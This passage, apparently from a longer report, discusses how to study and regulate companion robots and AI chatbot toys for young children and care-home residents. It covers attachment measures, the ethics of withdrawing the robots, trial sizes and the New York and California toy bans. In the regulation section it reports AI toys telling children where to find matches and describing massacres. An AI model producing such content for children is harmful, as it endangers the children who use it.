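| Health and development | Language tests, sleep, growth | Falls, weight, prescriptions, hospital admissions, deaths |

The best-known recorder for young children is the LENA device, which fits in a vest pocket. Its software estimates how often the child and an adult answer each other within a few seconds. In a home with a talking toy, researchers would have to check some recordings by ear, because if the software mistook the toy's voice for an adult's, the toy would appear to have increased human conversation.

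For the Attachment Q-Sort, an observer watches a child at home, usually for a couple of hours, then sorts 90 cards, each describing a behaviour, from most to least like the child. Researchers compare the result with experts' description of a very secure child. The Q-Sort suits a deployment better than the Strange Situation because it covers a wider age range and does not require anyone to leave the child with a stranger.

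Observers using the Quality of Interactions Schedule sort each exchange between staff and residents into one of five types: positive social, positive care, neutral, negative protective and negative restrictive. A carer who says only "arms up" while pulling off a man's jumper would probably score as neutral, but one who asks about his grandson as she does it would score as positive care. Both spend the same number of minutes with him, so measuring time alone would miss the difference.

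The UCLA scale measures loneliness with 20 questions and gives a score from 20 to 80. The short Lubben scale measures isolation with questions about how many relatives and friends a person hears from, can talk to privately and could call on for help. Using both would fill the gap in measuring isolation that Satake and colleagues found. Neither scale works for people with severe dementia, and staff who answer on a resident's behalf will know whether the resident has a robot, so their hopes for it could bias their answers. Health records are less prone to this bias, and the home already keeps them.

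### When does a tie to a robot count as a bond?

Researchers have often reported "bonding" with a robot after a single session. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, propose four questions that a study should answer before its authors use such words:

1. Is there a tie at all? It has to outlast the novelty and matter to the person, who must also seek out the robot and be distressed when something interrupts their contact.
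2. Is the tie selective? The person has to prefer this robot to a matched alternative, ideally an identical unit.
3. What does the robot regulate? Its presence might, for example, reduce the body's response to stress.
4. Does the robot provide security? The person has to seek it out when frightened, ill or tired, and use it as a base for exploring.

A tie counts as an attachment only if the answers to questions 1, 2 and 4 are yes. Positive answers to questions 1, 2 and 3 establish what Khan and Blagrove call an affective social bond, in which a particular partner helps to regulate someone's emotional and bodily state. They apply the procedure to 16 cases from published research and find no attachments or affective social bonds.

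| Classification | What the study has to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | A selective tie that provides security | None |
| Affective social bond | A selective tie that regulates the person's state | None |
| Affiliative preference | A selective tie, with no test of regulation | Aibo owners who paid for repairs instead of replacing their robot dog |
| Affectional tie | A lasting tie, with no test of selectivity | Families who kept a reading robot for four years |
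| Non-specific regulation | A change in the person's state that might not depend on this particular robot | Children who touched a robot more during a separation at home |
| No relationship to classify | None of the above | Toddlers with QRIO in San Diego |

Selectivity is easier to test with robots than with people or animals. Researchers can offer a girl her own robot alongside an identical one, and can copy her stored conversations from the first to the second. If she still wants her own, she prefers that individual machine. If she is happy with either, as long as it has the conversations, she is probably fond of a character that the company could reproduce.

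Khan and Blagrove argue that preference, bodily regulation and security depend on different mechanisms, so a great deal of one does not amount to another. They therefore reject the spectrum from weak to strong attachment that Rabb and colleagues proposed. Their argument is a good reason to report the answers about each one separately.

Their labels can mislead, though, and the four answers are more informative. The QRIO study falls into the bottom category because nobody recorded whether the toddlers missed the robot or how much it mattered to them, which doesn't show that they had no tie to it. Khan and Blagrove themselves insist on distinguishing "not met" from "not tested". They are also more lenient with the reading robot, which they count as an affectional tie although nobody had tested for separation distress there either.

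The procedure also tests only the child's bond with the robot. Parents would want to know whether the child still comes to them. Nursery staff or parents could keep a diary of who the child goes to when hurt or upset while an adult and the robot are both nearby.

Khan and Blagrove warn that care providers could use evidence that residents bond with robots to justify employing fewer people. To prevent this, they want researchers to report exactly what a robot regulates instead of claiming a general "social bond". This would help a little, but a manager who wants to save money could quote "reduces stress" as easily as "forms bonds". Residents would be better protected if the home published its count of staff time and agreed not to let it fall.

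### Taking the machine away

A withdrawal test shows whether benefits last without the robot and whether losing it does harm. Khan and Blagrove argue strongly against deliberately separating children or care-home residents from a robot to find out. They reason that the test becomes more harmful as it becomes more informative. Removing a robot after three days upsets hardly anyone, but there is probably no bond to study. After a year a bond may well have formed, but the person agreed to the study before it existed.

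This objection applies more to abrupt removal after long use than to the 2026 home study in which families put a recently acquired Qrobot away for eight weeks, though even there a child could not really have refused. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by studying interruptions that happen anyway, such as when a robot breaks down, a server fails or a family goes on holiday without the toy. They can record mood, sleep and human contact before and after the interruption. A broken robot annoys even someone who isn't fond of it, so a comparison helps, such as a television that breaks down in another home.

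Most trials also end with the research team collecting the robots, which Khan and Blagrove point out that teams tend to treat as routine administration. Taking a robot away is a withdrawal even if nobody measures it. Beforehand, the team should ask for consent again, reduce use gradually, and arrange human company for the hours the robot used to fill. Afterward, it should check on people more than once, because Schulz's former residents declined after their student visitors left. Better still, people who have come to rely on a robot could keep it.

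Buyers should ask about involuntary withdrawal before they sign a contract. Khan and Blagrove note that no current law obliges a company to maintain a companion robot it has discontinued, or to give notice in proportion to how long people have used it. The contract could require six months' notice and a version that works without the company's servers.

### How long to watch, and when to stop

A trial should last well beyond the novelty period, which Khan and Blagrove put at at least a few weeks. Six months seems a reasonable minimum for older adults, since relatives take time to change their visiting habits. For toddlers, a year or two would be better, because language and friendships develop slowly. Checks one month and six months after the robot leaves would catch immediate distress and slower decline.

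Researchers and managers should set the stopping rules before anyone becomes attached to the robot or the savings. Some events should end use immediately, such as an injury or a toy giving a child dangerous advice. Other problems need a threshold. For example, a home might pause the robots if staff social time falls by more than three minutes per resident per day at two checks in a row, or return them if there is no benefit after six months. Someone with no stake in the purchase should apply the rules.

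Acting only when two checks in a row show a large decline prevents many false alarms. Suppose that a home makes 12 monthly checks, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of showing a large decline when nothing has really changed. The chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 46 per cent if one such check is enough to raise the alarm, but under 3 per cent if it takes two in a row. However, a real decline goes on for an extra month before anyone acts, so the rule would not suit dangers to life.

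### An invented care home

Suppose that a home with 40 residents gives each of them a talking companion robot. All the numbers here are made up.

| Average per resident | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (20 to 80, lower is better) | 44 | 40 |
| Conversation with the robot | None | 25 minutes a day |
| Staff social time | 18 minutes a day | 10 minutes a day |

Each resident has lost eight minutes a day with staff, or about 49 hours a year. Across the home, staff spend 5 hours and 20 minutes less with residents every day, which is two-thirds of an eight-hour shift. A manager who measured only loneliness would miss this loss and call the deployment a success. So would one who measured only total interaction, which rose from 18 minutes to 35.

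The home could detect a change of this size by having an observer note what each resident was doing every 15 minutes from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Five days would produce 9,600 observations. Staff would be socialising with a resident in about 240 of them before the robots arrived and about 133 afterwards. Observers would need residents' agreement to look into bedrooms, or would have to rely on staff diaries there.

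The manager still needs to know why both numbers changed. If loneliness also fell by two points in similar homes without robots, the robots can account for at most half of the improvement. If staff social time stayed at 18 minutes in those homes, a general staff shortage probably does not explain the drop in staff time. Carers may have assumed that a resident talking to a robot did not need them, or the manager may have already left a vacancy unfilled.

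The lost minutes can matter even if residents report feeling less lonely. A carer who stops for a chat may notice a swollen ankle or an untouched lunch, and residents with severe dementia could not have answered the loneliness questions. Some residents may prefer the robot to a hurried carer, and their own answers deserve more weight than an observer's opinion of what is good for them. But the figures do not show how residents would feel with both the robot and the full 18 minutes.

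The home can find that out by restoring the eight minutes and keeping the robots. If loneliness falls to 37, residents were missing the staff. If it stays at 40, the extra time may be doing little for loneliness, though before cutting it again the manager should check residents' health and how those who couldn't answer are doing. A server failure that stopped the robots for a week would also be informative. If loneliness rose to 47, residents would be worse off than before the home bought the robots, because they would no longer have the staff time that once made up for a dull week.

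### How many people a trial needs

One home cannot show how robots affect residents in general. The planners of the larger WHELD trial took 0.3 of a standard deviation as the smallest worthwhile benefit, which is close to the effect on loneliness in the Tokyo trial. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that size, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive, researchers need this many people in each group:

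2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 174

The 1.96 comes from the false-positive limit and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. If people's scores before and after the trial correlate at 0.7, adjusting for their starting scores cuts the number to about 89.

The figure of 174 residents per group is valid only if each resident provides independent evidence. Residents of one home share carers, food and a manager, so their results tend to be alike. The intracluster correlation measures this similarity as the share of the total variation that lies between homes. With a correlation of 0.05 and 20 residents per home, researchers have to multiply the sample by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.95. They then need about 340 residents in each group, or 17 homes of 20, which makes 34 homes altogether.

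Recruiting more residents per home would be a poor substitute for recruiting more homes. With 40 residents per home, each group would need about 13 homes but more than 500 residents. Researchers would also have to recruit extra residents to allow for deaths. If a quarter died during the trial, as in WHELD, researchers would need to recruit about 27 per home to finish with 20.

Lost human contact may be much easier to detect than a modest improvement in mood. If average staff social time had a standard deviation of five minutes between homes, about eight homes in each group would be enough to detect an eight-minute fall. A trial large enough to show that a robot reduces loneliness should therefore also detect a fall in staff contact of that size.

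### Research with babies

No ethics committee should let researchers assign babies to the near-exclusive care of a robot. Studies of children raised in institutions give good reason to expect harm, some of which could be permanent, and a baby can't consent or leave. The same objection rules out replacing a familiar night carer with a machine, or having a robot answer a baby's cries for weeks while adults stay away.

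A trial of sole care by robots would use a lottery to take responsive adults away. The Bucharest trial does not set a precedent for this, because its lottery moved children into care that the researchers expected to be better.

Researchers can still learn from sessions that last minutes with a parent close by, as in the still-face procedure. They can observe families who have already bought a device, though those families may differ from others in many ways. They can also run randomised trials that add to usual care without replacing any of it. For example, some babies could play with a robot while a parent sits beside them, and others could get the same amount of extra play from a person.

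The most useful trial might test a robot that never touches the baby. Researchers could randomly give some new parents a machine that folds laundry and washes dishes, then film both groups playing with their babies and count conversational turns. If the parents spent the time they saved with their babies, the robot would have increased responsive care. If they spent it on their phones or on paid work, the robot would not have done so, although the extra income or rest might help the baby in other ways.

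The Korean orphanage trial is a harder case. Adding a group that got its extra stimulation from a machine would take no care away from anyone, but an orphanage might use a good result to justify cutting carers. The researchers should get the orphanage to agree beforehand to keep all its carers, and should stop the trial if it breaks that agreement.

### Test the toys or ban them?

American states have begun to ban AI toys before anyone has run trials like these. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's five-year ban on 24 November 2026, King (2026) reports in *New York bans AI chatbot toys*. Violators face civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026).

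California's ban, Senate Bill 867, became law on 10 September. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) covers toys for under-16s that contain a "companion chatbot", and it expires on 1 January 2031. The definition requires that the chatbot can sustain a relationship over several interactions, so a toy that answered questions about dinosaurs but kept no memory of the child between conversations might remain legal. Legislators have banned the toys most likely to offer some continuity, which makes sense if they fear attachment more than bad answers.

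The criminologist Sameer Hinduja objected to the ban before the governor signed it. In *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026), he argues that nobody can study a year of ordinary use if the toys can't be sold. He also thinks a ban removes any reason for companies to invest in safety, since it applies to careful and careless firms alike, and that it leaves children with the chatbots on their phones. In a national survey by Hinduja and Justin Patchin, three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience.

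Hinduja's main example is Kumma, a teddy bear that told testers where to find matches. After US PIRG published its findings, the company withdrew the bear, audited its safety and returned it to the market within weeks with those faults fixed. This is a fair argument for public testing, but the company fixed only its own toy. A year later, TechSpot reports, journalists found that a plush cat for children as young as three would describe firing squads and massacres. Testers can find bad content in an afternoon, but a gradual loss of conversation with parents would take months to measure and would not make a shocking headline.

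Hinduja is right that a ban produces no evidence by itself, but unrestricted sales had led to only a handful of small studies on young children. Companies had little reason to pay for a trial that might count against them, and parents had no way to demand one.

New York's legislators anticipated part of his objection. As introduced, New York State Senate bill *S. 9408* (2026) required state officials to report within four years on whether the toys create emotional attachment and dependency, and whether they replace human interaction. These are much better subjects to study than content alone. But the same draft banned distributing the toys, with no exception for research, so a laboratory that gave out 350 of them for a trial might have broken the law. An exemption for approved studies would solve this, like the one that lets doctors give patients unlicensed drugs in clinical trials.

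The bans could also serve as an experiment. Researchers could compare children in New York and California with children in states where the toys remain on sale, if they measured both groups before the bans start in early 2027. Families can still buy the toys across a state border, and large retailers have already dropped some of them, so the difference in use may be too small to be informative.

California has put more emphasis on testing for chatbots that aren't in toys. On the day he signed SB 867, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbot operators and lets families sue over actual harm, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The law partly answers Hinduja's complaint about phones. How much the audits reveal about relationships will depend on whether auditors examine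 changes in a child's human contact as well as what the chatbot says.

A temporary ban on toys for toddlers seems reasonable as long as the state pays for research during the ban, because toddlers can't report a problem and could be harmed the most. For older children, regulators would probably learn more by allowing sales on condition of testing.

Neither toy ban protects older adults. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published for comment draft rules on human-like AI services that would. Providers would have to help older users name an emergency contact and could not offer them an imitation of a relative. Companies also could not make replacing social interaction a design goal. A company could easily deny having such a goal, so inspectors would learn more by comparing, for example, how often a user's daughter called before and after the robot arrived.
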